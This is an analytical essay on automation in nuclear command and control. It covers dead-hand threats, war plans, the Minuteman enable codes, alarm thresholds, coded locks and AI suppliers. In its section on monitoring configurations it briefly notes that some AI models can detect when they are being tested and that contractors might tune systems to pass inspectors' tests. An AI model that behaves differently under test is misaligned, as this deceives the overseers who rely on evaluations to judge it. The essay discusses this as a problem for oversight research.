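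Schwartz and Horowitz offer two possible reasons why MPs backed down even though they did not find the threat more credible. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when facing a computer they could not reason or bargain with, and so preferred to avoid the worst case. Or they may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters if the threat was unprecedented. The experiment did not test either explanation.

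The public thought an automated threat more likely to lead to nuclear use by mistake, even if NATO stayed behind the line. The MPs did not, perhaps because they were more confident that a state would test such a system before using it. Fear of an accident may help an aggressor by pushing the target to give in, but giving in protects the target less if an accident could happen anyway.

### Believing that the leader has let go

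Giving up the ability to stop a retaliatory launch makes a threat more credible only if the adversary can tell that the leader has given it up, and this is hard to verify when the launch is controlled by software. A leader could announce an automated system and secretly keep a way to stop it, and would have good reason to, since this would keep the benefit of the threat and avoid the danger. An adversary who suspects this must again judge whether the leader would really go through with a nuclear attack.

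The experiments mostly removed this problem by telling respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. Real agencies might learn that a system existed without knowing whether someone could override it. A comparison of the first two studies suggests that this may matter. When Schwartz and Horowitz removed the statement that a computer would have the final decision, the effect on the public's willingness to back down was no longer significant. However, the studies used different samples, so the wording may not be the reason.

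Calling automation central control is misleading for this kind of threat. The leader chooses the red line and the response, and no general can change them, but automation strengthens the threat only to the extent that the leader also appears unable to change them. A leader who can still call off the launch keeps central control, but automation then adds little to the leader's word. Giving up that ability fixes the policy, but the leader loses control over what happens next. A leader might prefer only to appear unable to call off the launch, but an adversary who realised this was a bluff would have no more reason to yield than before.

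Perimeter was meant to ensure retaliation after the Soviet leaders were dead, and a working link to them kept it from acting. The leaders could therefore keep control while they lived and still have a credible deterrent, since an enemy who knew about the system needed only to believe that killing them would not prevent a response. They gave up much of the deterrent's value by keeping the system secret.

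## Automation as delegation to the people who design and set it

Perimeter's sensors compared shocks and pressure waves with a rule, and somebody had to decide how strong a shock would count as a nuclear explosion. Whoever did so may have had as much influence over a Soviet launch as the duty officers in the bunker. Choosing the rules, thresholds, data, codes and options with which an automated system works is called configuring it. One view of automation is that it gives power to the people who do the configuring:

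1. What an automated system does in a crisis depends on how people configured it.
2. Leaders cannot make most of those choices themselves, or check them.
3. People who make a choice that no superior can check have practical power over what follows from it.
4. Therefore, a leader who automates part of nuclear command delegates to the people who configure it.

The first premise is nearly true by definition for written rules, but less certain for trained models. The second is plausible for a command system with hundreds of parts and a president who may have less than ten minutes to decide. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, note that people verify the output of American warning systems, but software configured in advance does much of the calculation because time is so short.

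The third premise is the most doubtful. An engineer who sets the threshold for an alarm that only wakes a general can influence a decision but has no use capability. If the alarm launches missiles automatically, the engineer could launch them by setting the threshold low enough, which is very close to use capability. For most real systems, then, the argument shows at most that leaders have lost some control over the decision. That makes control less assertive, even if nobody below them has gained the means to fire.

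It also matters who does the configuring:

| Who configures | Typical choice | Civilian–military axis | Centre–periphery axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| War planners | Target options | Towards the military | Little change, since planners work at a headquarters |
| Officers in charge of procedures | Codes and who keeps them | Towards the military | Towards the crews, if crews get the codes |
| Civilian engineers in government | Alarm thresholds | Stays civilian, but moves away from elected leaders | Depends on who can override them |
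| Contractors and AI companies | Software, training data, terms of use | Civilian, but outside government | Out of the chain of command |

### The war plan's prepared options

The Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the American nuclear war plan, matched weapons to targets in advance. Planners at Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Omaha prepared it under the supervision of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the secretary of defense. A president could order only what the forces had ready to carry out, so the plan limited the president's choices much as a machine's settings limit its operator's.

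President Kennedy faced this in 1961, when the Soviet Union threatened the Western position in Berlin. That September, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's briefing to him, *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), presented the plan as "the optimum employment" of American nuclear forces. A week earlier, the White House aide Carl Kaysen had objected in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) that planners had written it well before the crisis and that its basic concepts might not fit the situation. Even with only an hour's warning, the plan would send almost 1,500 weapons.

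According to Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, Kennedy's military adviser then passed on questions about whether an attack could leave out cities, China or Eastern Europe. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied in October that the plan was "far better than anything previously in existence" and that forces which might not survive a first strike left little room for flexibility. Burr concludes that Kennedy had no military alternative to the massive attack. The Chiefs also had strategic reasons for their position. In June, Lemnitzer had warned in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara* that a policy of controlled response and pauses for negotiation would make the American deterrent less credible.

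Defense Secretary McNamara got a revised plan with five options, but it remained massively destructive, according to the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007). The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the revision suggests how little civilians knew about it. In July 1962 McNamara asked for tables of the weapons, expected damage and casualties under each option. The tables were due on 1 October, but the plan took effect on 1 August. Two of his civilian aides had already advised him that the planners had followed their guidance and that he did not need to disapprove the result. That September, Lemnitzer suggested keeping the president's briefing book in the Joint Chiefs' war room, a few minutes from the White House.

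President Nixon inherited much the same options in 1969. *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options* (Burr, 2005) reports that by 1971 the smallest of the five options used about 3,200 weapons and the largest about 4,200. Presidents could exempt whole countries and spare the command centres in Moscow and Beijing, but they had no option for a small attack.

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wanted smaller options and had trouble finding out which ones already existed. After Kissinger visited Omaha in March 1970, SAC's commander reported that the briefers had deliberately not gone into "certain aspects" of the plan. In January 1973 one of Kissinger's staff described nuclear policy as an issue that "for too long has been out of the President's control". Nixon signed an order for limited options a year later, and the first plan based on it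 took effect in early 1976, after he had left office.

The planners were only partly to blame for the delay. Burr notes that Nixon showed little enthusiasm in 1970 when Kissinger asked for a study, and a later SAC commander said that designing limited options would require a presidential directive.

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, makes a much stronger accusation in *Mad Fiction* (2014). He argues that SAC's planners made the plan depend so heavily on launching before Soviet warheads landed that presidents lost any real ability to wait. He quotes General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, who said the planners had "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch". Butler was in a position to know, but Blair's description of the planners as "a rogue force" goes further than Burr's documents do, since the planners worked under guidance that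 the defense secretary had approved. The documents do support the second premise. Two presidents had full authority over the plan, and neither could change it in the time a crisis would have allowed.

### The Minuteman codes

War planners could limit a president's choices, but they could not fire the missiles. A different setting may have given launch crews that ability without the defense secretary's knowledge.

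Minuteman missiles, first deployed in 1962, would not respond to the crew's keys until the crew had sent them an "enable" command. Blair claims that until 1977 crews sent it using a code of eight zeros that they all knew. He recounts in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that when he asked McNamara about these locks in January 2004, McNamara had thought they worked and was furious to learn otherwise.

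The Air Force denies the claim. When the House Armed Services Committee asked about it, the Air Force answered that "a code consisting of eight zeroes has never been used" to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own documents. A 1973 manual states that the code switches would normally be at 00000000. The launch checklist told a crew member to turn the enable switch, with no step for entering a code. A 1978 manual added that step. According to SAC's official history for 1977, the command made the change because it wanted to save money by letting one of the two officers sleep on duty. This required removing the enable code from the launch centre to end its "independent launch capability".

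The official history is the best evidence, because SAC's historians wrote it decades before the dispute. It shows that the crews had the code until 1977, which is the most important point for command. The Air Force's denial might still be literally true if the zeros were only a resting position that released a different code inside the panel, but a crew would have been just as able to launch. Blair's documents do not show who chose the arrangement in the 1960s, or whether anyone deliberately misled McNamara.

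If Blair is right, the setting moved use capability from the centre to the periphery and from civilians to the military. The officers in Omaha who allowed it gave the crews the ability to fire, but gained no new ability to fire themselves. As a result, a device meant to make control assertive left it delegative. The main remaining safeguard was the rule that two officers must act together, and Blair writes that crews had been breaking it for years by sleeping on duty.

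### Moving an alarm threshold

American warning software already raises alerts when sensor data pass preset thresholds, according to Saltini and colleagues. Suppose a future version uses a trained classifier that scores every heat source from 0 to 1. The satellites detect 10,000 harmless heat sources a year that look a little like missiles, and testers have 1,000 simulated launches. The numbers in this example are invented.

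| Alarm threshold | Simulated launches missed, out of 1,000 | False alarms per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 150 |

After an exercise in which the classifier misses a submarine launch, an engineer lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80. The classifier now misses 1% of simulated launches instead of 3%, and false alarms rise from 4 a year to 20.

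Whether the new threshold is better depends on how likely an attack is. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 each year, the new threshold catches one additional attack every 50,000 years on average (1/1,000 × 20/1,000 per year) and produces 800,000 additional false alarms over that time. If the chance is 1 in 10, it produces 8,000 additional false alarms for each additional attack it catches. The engineer who set the threshold has therefore made a judgement about how likely war is and how many false alarms are worth accepting to detect one attack. Presidents would normally expect to make such judgements themselves, with help from their intelligence agencies.

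The American rule that two kinds of sensor must agree would remove most of the false alarms. If radar wrongly confirmed one in 1,000 false alarms, one would pass both checks about once every 250 years at the old threshold and once every 50 years at the new one. This assumes that the two sensors fail independently, but the sensors might make the same mistakes if one contractor had trained software for both on the same simulated attacks.

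A contractor might describe a lower warning threshold as improved sensitivity in a routine software update, and an officer in the programme office might sign for the whole package. The officer would have the formal power to refuse, but the contractor would have made the choice. If the warning command set the threshold itself, the choice would stay near the centre, though the military would be making it. In either case, the president might notice only that emergency calls had become more frequent.

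The trade-off can also shift even if nobody changes the threshold. If engineers retrain the classifier on new data, it may give the same heat source a different score. An alarm set at 0.90 would then sound for different events, and a record of threshold changes would contain no entry for the shift.

### Monitoring a configuration

Feaver's later book, *Armed servants* (2003), helps explain why leaders lose track of such choices. Feaver treated civilian leaders as principals and the military as their agents, and argued that officers obey partly according to whether they expect civilians to catch and punish them if they do not. Ashbrook's *Civilian Rumsfeld* summarizes Feaver's question as whether the agent is "working" or "shirking", and adds that principals are likely to monitor less intrusively when monitoring is more burdensome. Agents can work hard and still be shirking in this sense;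 SAC's planners, for example, worked hard on a plan that several presidents disliked.

Agents also tend to know more about the work than the principal does. Kissinger, for example, depended on SAC's officers to tell him what was in their plan. The Minuteman codes were a different kind of failure, because a civilian inspector with a launch manual could have found the problem in an afternoon, but nobody with the authority to object seems to have looked.

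A configuration is in one respect easier to monitor than an officer, because an inspector can read its settings but cannot read an officer's intentions. Leaders can have a team that does not answer to the builders test the system on cases the builders have never seen. They can also require a record of every change, including the reason and who approved it. A separate office could hold the approved version and compare it with the installed one using a digital fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software.

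These measures would probably have caught both the zeros and the lowered threshold, but they bring back the always/never dilemma. If engineers need approval from a distant office, they may be unable to repair a failing sensor during an attack. The inspectors also become agents who need monitoring, and they may have to come from the same few companies that build the systems. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, expected that officers who felt new technology eroding their autonomy would bargain tacitly with the president over resources. Contractors might respond to closer monitoring by building systems that do well on the inspectors' tests.

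The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) proposes independent, periodic reviews of nuclear systems that take account of AI. It warns that reviewers may no longer be able to assume, as they could in earlier reviews, that systems behave largely as designed or that testers can adequately validate them. It also points out that advanced AI developers generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. The agents therefore have only a partial advantage in knowledge.

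All these methods are weaker for trained models. A change record can show that a company retrained a model in March, but not what the model will now do in an unfamiliar crisis. Custody ensures that the model file stays the same, but the model may still behave unexpectedly when its inputs are new. Tests cover only the cases someone tried, and some models can detect when they are being tested. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds that a principal sees an AI agent only through the records of its activity, and that the agent may keep learning after it receives its authority.

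Punishment is also harder to use. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that economists and lawyers developed their theories of agency around human beings. A government could still punish the engineers, which would encourage care, but it would struggle to tell negligence from a failure nobody could have foreseen.

This is a problem for the argument as well as for oversight. If the makers of a model cannot predict what it will do in a crisis, they influence its behaviour but do not control it. Some of the power that a leader gives up goes to them, because they choose the training data and goals. The rest goes to no person, so it is more accurate to say that the leader has delegated that part to the machine.

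### AI companies as suppliers

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) observes that dependence on outside vendors reduces a government's effective control over the work it delegates to AI. In 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fought publicly over such control. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the use of its model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute was not about nuclear weapons.

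In January, Pete Hegseth ordered his department, the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, arguing that fully autonomous weapons needed safeguards that did not yet exist. Earlier that day, the department's spokesman had said that it had no interest in either of the disputed uses but wanted the model "for all lawful purposes", as quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. On that account, the two sides disagreed less about the uses than about who had the right to rule them out.

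*Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) confirmed in March that the department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged this in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national-security risk in the continued use of Claude (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

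A supplier can therefore refuse to sell on the government's terms, but the government can replace it. The supplier has much less power than SAC's planners had. Its power is greater in the short run, because the department allowed up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and a nuclear crisis could be over in an hour.

Contract terms limit what a soldier is permitted to do with a model, but a soldier who breaks them may still get an answer. If the company trains the model to refuse, it limits what the soldier can do, much as a coded lock does. The Pentagon seems to have understood this difference. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports from records released in a lawsuit that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes October guidance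 meant to support President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI. Through such requirements, the buyer also helps configure the model.

Dispositions that nobody chose are probably a greater concern than refusals, which are at least visible. One example is the differences Jensen and colleagues found in how often models from various developers recommended nuclear threats or use. A contract cannot easily cover a tendency that neither side knows about. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent 2026) describes a bill that would create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors. This would be monitoring in Feaver's sense, but companies could report only the tendencies they had found.

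There is no public evidence that a commercial language model is part of the chain that carries a launch order. The closest link that Saltini and colleagues document is research, including OpenAI's agreement to let cleared scientists at three American nuclear weapons laboratories test its reasoning models.

### The staff-work objection

No leader has ever commanded nuclear forces without a staff. Officials spent more than two years turning Eisenhower's authorization into instructions, and no president designs radars or compiles target lists. If every choice a leader does not check counts as delegation, every nuclear force is delegative, and Feaver's distinction between assertive and delegative command no longer separates one force from another.

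One reply is that automation differs in scale and opacity. A careless officer affects one post on one shift, while a badly chosen threshold affects every reading from every satellite until someone corrects it. Staff officers can explain their advice when a commander asks. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that an AI agent that chooses which sources to consult shares in the decision, because its choice determines what information the commander has. It adds that coordinating software may take over exchanges that staff used to manage. Those exchanges gave people a chance to notice that something was wrong.

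These are differences of degree, and the SIOP was vast and opaque with very little automation. The stronger reply is that a machine may act on a choice before any person has reviewed it. A target option that a president can read and reject is a proposal, even if a staff officer wrote every word. If a machine fires when a threshold is crossed, no one can review and reject that choice once the crisis begins.

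The objection therefore defeats the general claim that automation delegates to its designers, but not the claim about particular settings. That claim depends on whether a leader could have discovered the choice and reversed it before it took effect. McNamara could have had the Minuteman codes changed if he had known about them. Kennedy knew what was wrong with the war plan but could not have replaced it during the Berlin crisis.

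## Automation as a tool of central control

If the Air Force had kept the Minuteman codes at headquarters from the beginning, as McNamara believed it had, no launch crew could have fired on its own. One view of automation generalizes from locks that work this way. A leader who gives a step of command to a machine delegates nothing and gains a firmer hold over everyone below:

1. Control is assertive when leaders hold both the decision to fire and the means of firing.
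2. A machine carries out the instruction that the leader gave it.
3. An officer in the same position might refuse that instruction or go beyond it.
4. Therefore, a leader who replaces the officer with a machine has more assertive control.

There is good evidence that officers can endanger central control. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) quotes a general who worried that Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, might not be stable. Power could launch the force under certain conditions: "it was in his hands, and he knew it".

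Slocombe (2006) argues in *Democratic Civilian Control of Nuclear Weapons* that civilian control has to cover use as well as non-use. An officer who ignores a valid order undermines that control just as one who fires without an order does.

The second premise is less secure. It holds for timers and simple rules, but a trained model may encounter cases the leader never decided. The argument is therefore strongest for simple devices, and the best example is the permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock on American nuclear weapons.

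### How the locks came about

Before President Kennedy took office, the United States had sent about 500 nuclear warheads to Europe in support of its NATO allies, according to a Pentagon briefing record held by the National Security Archive. American troops were supposed to keep control of them. At one German airfield, inspectors found an aircraft ready to take off with working nuclear weapons and a German pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry planned to shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, but Harold Agnew, an American weapons scientist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

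According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy wondered whether such arrangements "actually conformed to law". He and McGeorge Bundy stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for locks were under way.

Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962 in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). An attached memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims, from the easiest to the hardest:

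- Stop a single deranged person from firing a weapon.
- Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
- Stop American or allied troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis or a battle.
- Make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it by force.

Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter troops from using weapons without authorization. It could not fully protect a stolen weapon, which would need a way to destroy itself if anyone tampered with it.

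Wiesner also estimated the cost of five programmes. The smallest, at about $3 million, covered Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft kept ready for quick take-off. Kennedy chose the largest, at about $23 million, which covered every weapon assigned to NATO, including those of American forces. Bellovin names distrust of allies as the original motive for the locks, but Kennedy's choice also took the ability to use the weapons away from American officers. *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (Stein and Feaver, 1987) lists battlefield commanders acting on their own among the dangers the locks addressed.

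Whether a lock centralized control depended on who held its code. Wiesner pointed out that people "at any echelon of command" could hold it. If the American officer guarding a weapon had the code, the weapon would be as ready as before. A president could also restore the old arrangement in an emergency by releasing codes to field units. Another memo at the National Security Archive, apparently by General Maxwell Taylor, advised that the locks' designers needed to know where in the chain of command the code would be.

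### Military resistance

The armed services strongly opposed the locks. According to Bellovin, officers resented the suggestion that the country could not trust them, and they feared that a lock would make weapons less reliable. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. The device was originally called a "Prohibited Action Link", but its developers changed the name, hoping that a softer one would appease the military.

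In his memo, Wiesner responded to the worry about reliability by arguing that the equipment was simple and would not make the weapon itself more likely to fail. Crews would have to receive a code, but they already had to receive an order to fire, and any link that could carry the order could carry the code.

This answer works only for crews that wait for an order from above. For forces under a commander with pre-delegated authority, such as General Norstad in Europe, a code held in Washington would have added a step that could fail, so the military objection was partly right.

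Congress pressed for tighter control, and the generals eventually saw an advantage in locks. Locked short-range weapons could be placed near the front line with less risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. Officers could no longer fire without authorisation, but they could spread their weapons more widely. This is the clearest example of a device extending central control, because the government could station weapons further from Washington without giving up control of them.

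Installation of the locks was slow, although the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme top priority. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey had no locks, so Kennedy had to rely on an order to the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without his permission. Bellovin reports that some American weapons in Greece or Turkey were still unprotected in 1974, and that half the locks were still mechanical combination locks in 1981.

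Later locks gave the centre finer control. They accept different codes for different groups of weapons, so a president can release one group and keep the rest locked. Entering too many wrong codes permanently disables the weapon. One designer wanted the locks to be extremely hard to bypass.

Slocombe still thinks measures involving people are almost as important as locks. These include screening staff, requiring several people to act together, and checking that orders are genuine. Good procedures can help with both sides of the always/never dilemma, while a lock helps only with "never".

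The locks also protect mainly before a war starts, because they cannot stop a crew that already has the code. An article in War on the Rocks notes that American safeguards focus on preventing use before the president authorizes it, and argues that unauthorized launch becomes a greater danger after a first limited strike.

### From withholding fire to firing

Coded locks on nuclear weapons took the ability to use them away from officers and gave it to whoever held the codes, so they are good evidence that automation can serve central control. But a lock can only prevent use, and the same reasoning does not obviously apply to a machine that can launch the weapons.

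A broken lock will most likely leave a weapon that does not work, whereas a broken automatic launch system may start a war. Nobody can fire a locked weapon until the centre sends a code, so each launch requires a new decision. A system that launches when a stated condition holds needs no new decision, so a leader who does nothing has in effect agreed to the launch. A system that retaliates by itself also has to establish that an attack has taken place, while a lock only has to compare one code with another.

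Some machines fall between these extremes because they carry out an order that a leader gives at the time. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes an American network from 1968 that sent launch orders to the forces. Somebody had to start it, but it could then transmit the orders even if an attack destroyed the command centres. A state could go further and let the leader's order launch missiles directly, without crews.

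| Device | What the leader must do at the time | What the device must establish | Likely result of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded lock | Have the code released | That the code is correct | The weapon does not work |
| Automatic transmission | Give the order | That the message is genuine | The order does not arrive, or a false one does |
| Crewless launch on a live order | Give the order | That the order is genuine | No launch, or a launch nobody ordered |
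| Launch when a condition holds | Nothing | That an attack has happened | No retaliation, or a launch nobody wanted |

Crewless launch, on an order the leader gives at the time, would also strengthen central control. The device would only have to check codes, and no crew could refuse. Such a system would be more assertive than the present American one, in which officers have to turn keys. It would also remove the last people who could stop a mistaken order, and a fault in it would be far more dangerous than a fault in a lock.

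Crewless vehicles would also strengthen central control. Russia is developing nuclear-armed underwater drones, as Schwartz and Horowitz note, and a drone has no captain who might fire without permission. But Horowitz and colleagues warn that someone could hack a crewless vehicle or that its operators could lose control of it.

The argument does not apply to a machine that launches by itself when a condition is met. Such a machine removes the leader's decision at the time of use as well as the officers, and assertive control requires leaders to keep that decision.

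### Leaders who change their minds or die

A leader who sets a machine to retaliate has made the decision in advance, but may change their mind before the machine acts. Suppose the machine is set to fire if a nuclear weapon destroys a city. A month later, a single missile destroys one during peace talks, and the leader suspects an accident and wants to wait. If the machine fires anyway, it carries out the leader's earlier decision against their current wishes.

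An off switch would solve this if the leader could always reach it in time, but it raises the same always/never dilemma as the weapon itself. A switch that is easy to use is also easier for an enemy or a disloyal aide to use, so designers have a reason to make it difficult.

Old settings can also outlast the policy behind them. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Russian missiles reportedly return to their wartime targets in the United States if they launch without a flight plan. A missile fired by mistake could therefore fly to a target that Russia's leaders had publicly set aside. Officers with pre-delegated authority also act on old instructions, but they may notice that circumstances have changed.

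If the leader is dead, it makes little sense to call the machine a tool of the leader's control. Like an executor carrying out a will, the machine may follow the dead leader's policy perfectly, but nobody at the centre is left to decide anything.

The case is worse if a lawful successor is alive. Suppose an American president dies in an attack, and the vice president takes office and wants to hold back. If only the dead president's codes can stop the machine, the new president cannot keep it from carrying out the dead president's orders. Designers could give codes to successors, but then the machine would need a rule for choosing between people who each claim to be in charge. Feaver and Geers worried about rival presidents even when officers had to choose between them.

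### Central control without civilians

A tool of central control strengthens whoever is at the centre, which in Pakistan, for example, is mostly the military. Slocombe adds that even a thoroughly undemocratic government can have very firm control of its weapons. A military junta could use coded locks or a crewless launch system to control its own colonels.

Even in the United States, the card the president carries does not unlock the weapons. Bellovin reports that air force bases hold the unlocking codes in encrypted form, while Slocombe says the locks need a key that comes only from political authorities. Both accounts can be true if the military releases the codes only on the president's order, but civilian control then depends partly on officers following that rule.

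Wellerstein observes that in practically every nuclear-armed state, the head of state alone has the authority to order nuclear use. Replacing every officer who could refuse that order with a machine would therefore increase one person's power. Whether this makes nuclear war less likely depends on whether the leader or the officers are more likely to make a terrible decision.

### Which states would want it

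Feaver expected a state's command system to depend mainly on its security environment and on relations between its civilians and its soldiers. A state has reason to give officers the means to fire if it could lose its leaders or weapons within minutes, and reason to withhold those means if its government does not trust the officers. Narang asked which factor would matter more when the two conflict, and Arceneaux thinks the older theories did not resolve this.

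To provide one, Arceneaux proposed three causes that states weigh together:

- A nearby enemy with stronger conventional forces, which could overrun the state or destroy its arsenal.
- Domestic threats to the regime, such as a coup.
- The military's organizational autonomy, meaning how far the armed forces run their own affairs.

A state facing a stronger enemy presumably has reason to delegate control of its nuclear weapons early, while a state that fears a coup has reason to keep control central. During a revolt by French generals against President de Gaulle, the government is said to have set off a nuclear device in Algeria to keep it out of the army's hands. An autonomous military is better able to get the arrangement it prefers, even when civilians want a different one. Arceneaux developed this explanation for countries other than the United States and the Soviet Union because the superpowers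 had almost unlimited money for their arsenals. Smaller nuclear powers often have weaker political institutions and face several conflicts at once.

Automation is attractive because it seems to remove the conflict between these pressures. It promises fast retaliation without requiring leaders to trust many officers. Combining the two main pressures gives four situations:

| | Leaders trust their officers | Leaders fear their officers |
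|---|---|---|
| **Arsenal likely to survive an attack** | Little need to automate | Locks, separate storage and close supervision |
| **Arsenal or command likely to be lost** | Pre-delegation, as under Eisenhower | Automated launch is most tempting |

Horowitz and colleagues expect states with insecure arsenals to accept more risk from automation, in early warning and target selection as well as in launch. They think states that feel sure they can retaliate have less to gain from it. They also suggested, before Johnson did, that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its forces to keep control among a few trusted people.

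The argument about insecure arsenals has better support. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared losing its command system. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues reported that Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, while American officials had the opposite priority. They linked this to China's doubts about its early warning and to its investment in AI that helps people recognize an attack. Because that AI supports human decisions, the investment does not show that China wants machines to launch nuclear weapons.

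The argument about distrustful regimes is plausible but has little evidence behind it. The Soviet leadership distrusted its officers, but Bellovin reports that it declined an American offer of lock technology in 1971, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people". Control was divided among the military, the KGB and a political officer, though a former Soviet general later implied that there were also some technical controls. Even Perimeter had duty officers in its bunker. North Korea fits the box in the table where automation is most tempting, but its 2026 constitution allows Kim Jong Un to delegate to an organization of people.

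A ruler who fears generals may also fear programmers. Automation reduces the number of people the ruler has to trust, but it gives more power to each of those who remain, including the engineers who maintain the system. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that political leaders are often reluctant to give up personal control over crucial decisions. That reluctance is probably greatest among rulers who most fear their own armed forces.

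### A model with invented numbers

A simple model shows how these pressures can change the best choice. Suppose a warning system raises an alarm. Let *q* be the chance that the attack is real, *a* the chance of failing to retaliate if it is, and *n* the chance of launching wrongly if it is not. *A* is the cost of failing to retaliate, and *N* is the cost of a wrongful launch. Then:

Expected loss = *q* × *a* × *A* + (1 − *q*) × *n* × *N*

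The state can let only the leader order a launch, pre-delegate launch authority to officers, or let a machine launch by itself. The numbers here are invented. One alarm in 100 is real, so *q* = 0.01, and *A* = 1.

| Who can launch | *a* | *n* | Loss per 1,000 alarms if *N* = 1 | Loss per 1,000 alarms if *N* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader only | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 6.10 | 6.99 |
| Officers | 0.1 | 0.005 | 5.95 | 50.50 |
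| Machine | 0.05 | 0.002 | 2.48 | 20.30 |

The leader rarely launches by mistake but often fails to retaliate, because an attack may kill the leader or cut the links to the forces. The machine has the lowest expected loss if the two errors are equally bad, but the leader has the lowest if a wrongful launch is ten times as bad as a failure to retaliate.

The leader's loss is 0.006*A* + 0.000099*N*, and the machine's is 0.0005*A* + 0.00198*N*. The machine has the smaller loss until *N* reaches about 2.9 times *A*, and the leader does above that.

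There is a good case that the true ratio is higher. A wrongful launch would kill a great many people and probably bring retaliation against the country that launched. Failing to retaliate would let the enemy escape punishment, but retaliation could not save the people already dead. However, the model leaves out deterrence. An enemy that knows retaliation is nearly certain may be less likely to attack, so a leader may put a high value on *A*.

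The choice also depends on how secure the arsenal is. Suppose the state has submarines and spare command posts, so that the leader fails to retaliate only 10% of the time. With *N* = 1, the leader's loss falls from 6.10 to 1.10 per 1,000 alarms, well below the machine's 2.48. Horowitz and colleagues expect this pattern, which suggests that a state can often gain more by protecting its forces and communications than by automating a launch.

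The leader also does better than the machine when fewer alarms are real. If only one alarm in 1,000 is real, the original figures give a loss of 0.70 for the leader and 2.05 for the machine, even when both errors are counted as equally bad. Nobody can measure *q*, since no warning system has detected a real nuclear attack.

In this example the machine makes both kinds of error less often than the officers, so pre-delegation is never the best choice. That result depends on the assumption that the machine would launch wrongly in only 0.2% of false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.2%, testers would need about 1,500 realistic, independent trials without a wrongful launch, because 0.998 to the power of 1,500 is roughly 0.05. One failure would raise the requirement to about 2,400 trials. Showing that the machine matches the leader's rate of 0.01% would take about 30,000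 trials without a failure.

Those trials would be hard to obtain. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, note that there are fortunately few data on failures of early warning, so most trials would be simulations. But 1,500 runs of one simulator are not independent if the simulator misrepresents false alarms. Engineers would also have to restart the count if they retrained the machine.

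*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that the effect of AI on stability may change as people gain experience with it. Experience in other fields could improve the software but would provide few examples of nuclear false alarms. An adversary might also feed the machine false data to provoke a launch or prevent one. Hruby and Miller warn that people often notice manipulated training data only after the system has made a mistake. A machine that passed all 1,500 trials could still err much more often against an opponent looking for cases the testers had missed.

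## AI advice and who really decides

A machine with no link to any weapon can still shape the decision to use one. If a president has eight minutes to decide, and a machine produced both the only assessment of what is happening and the only recommended response, the president holds the decision mostly in name. This is still not delegation in Feaver's sense, because nobody below the president has gained the means to fire.

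### AI in American nuclear command today

Governments disclose very little about AI advice in nuclear command. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, writes that the public does not know how any state uses AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command. This holds for advice to leaders, but is slightly too strong as a general claim because NORAD's Pathfinder is public.

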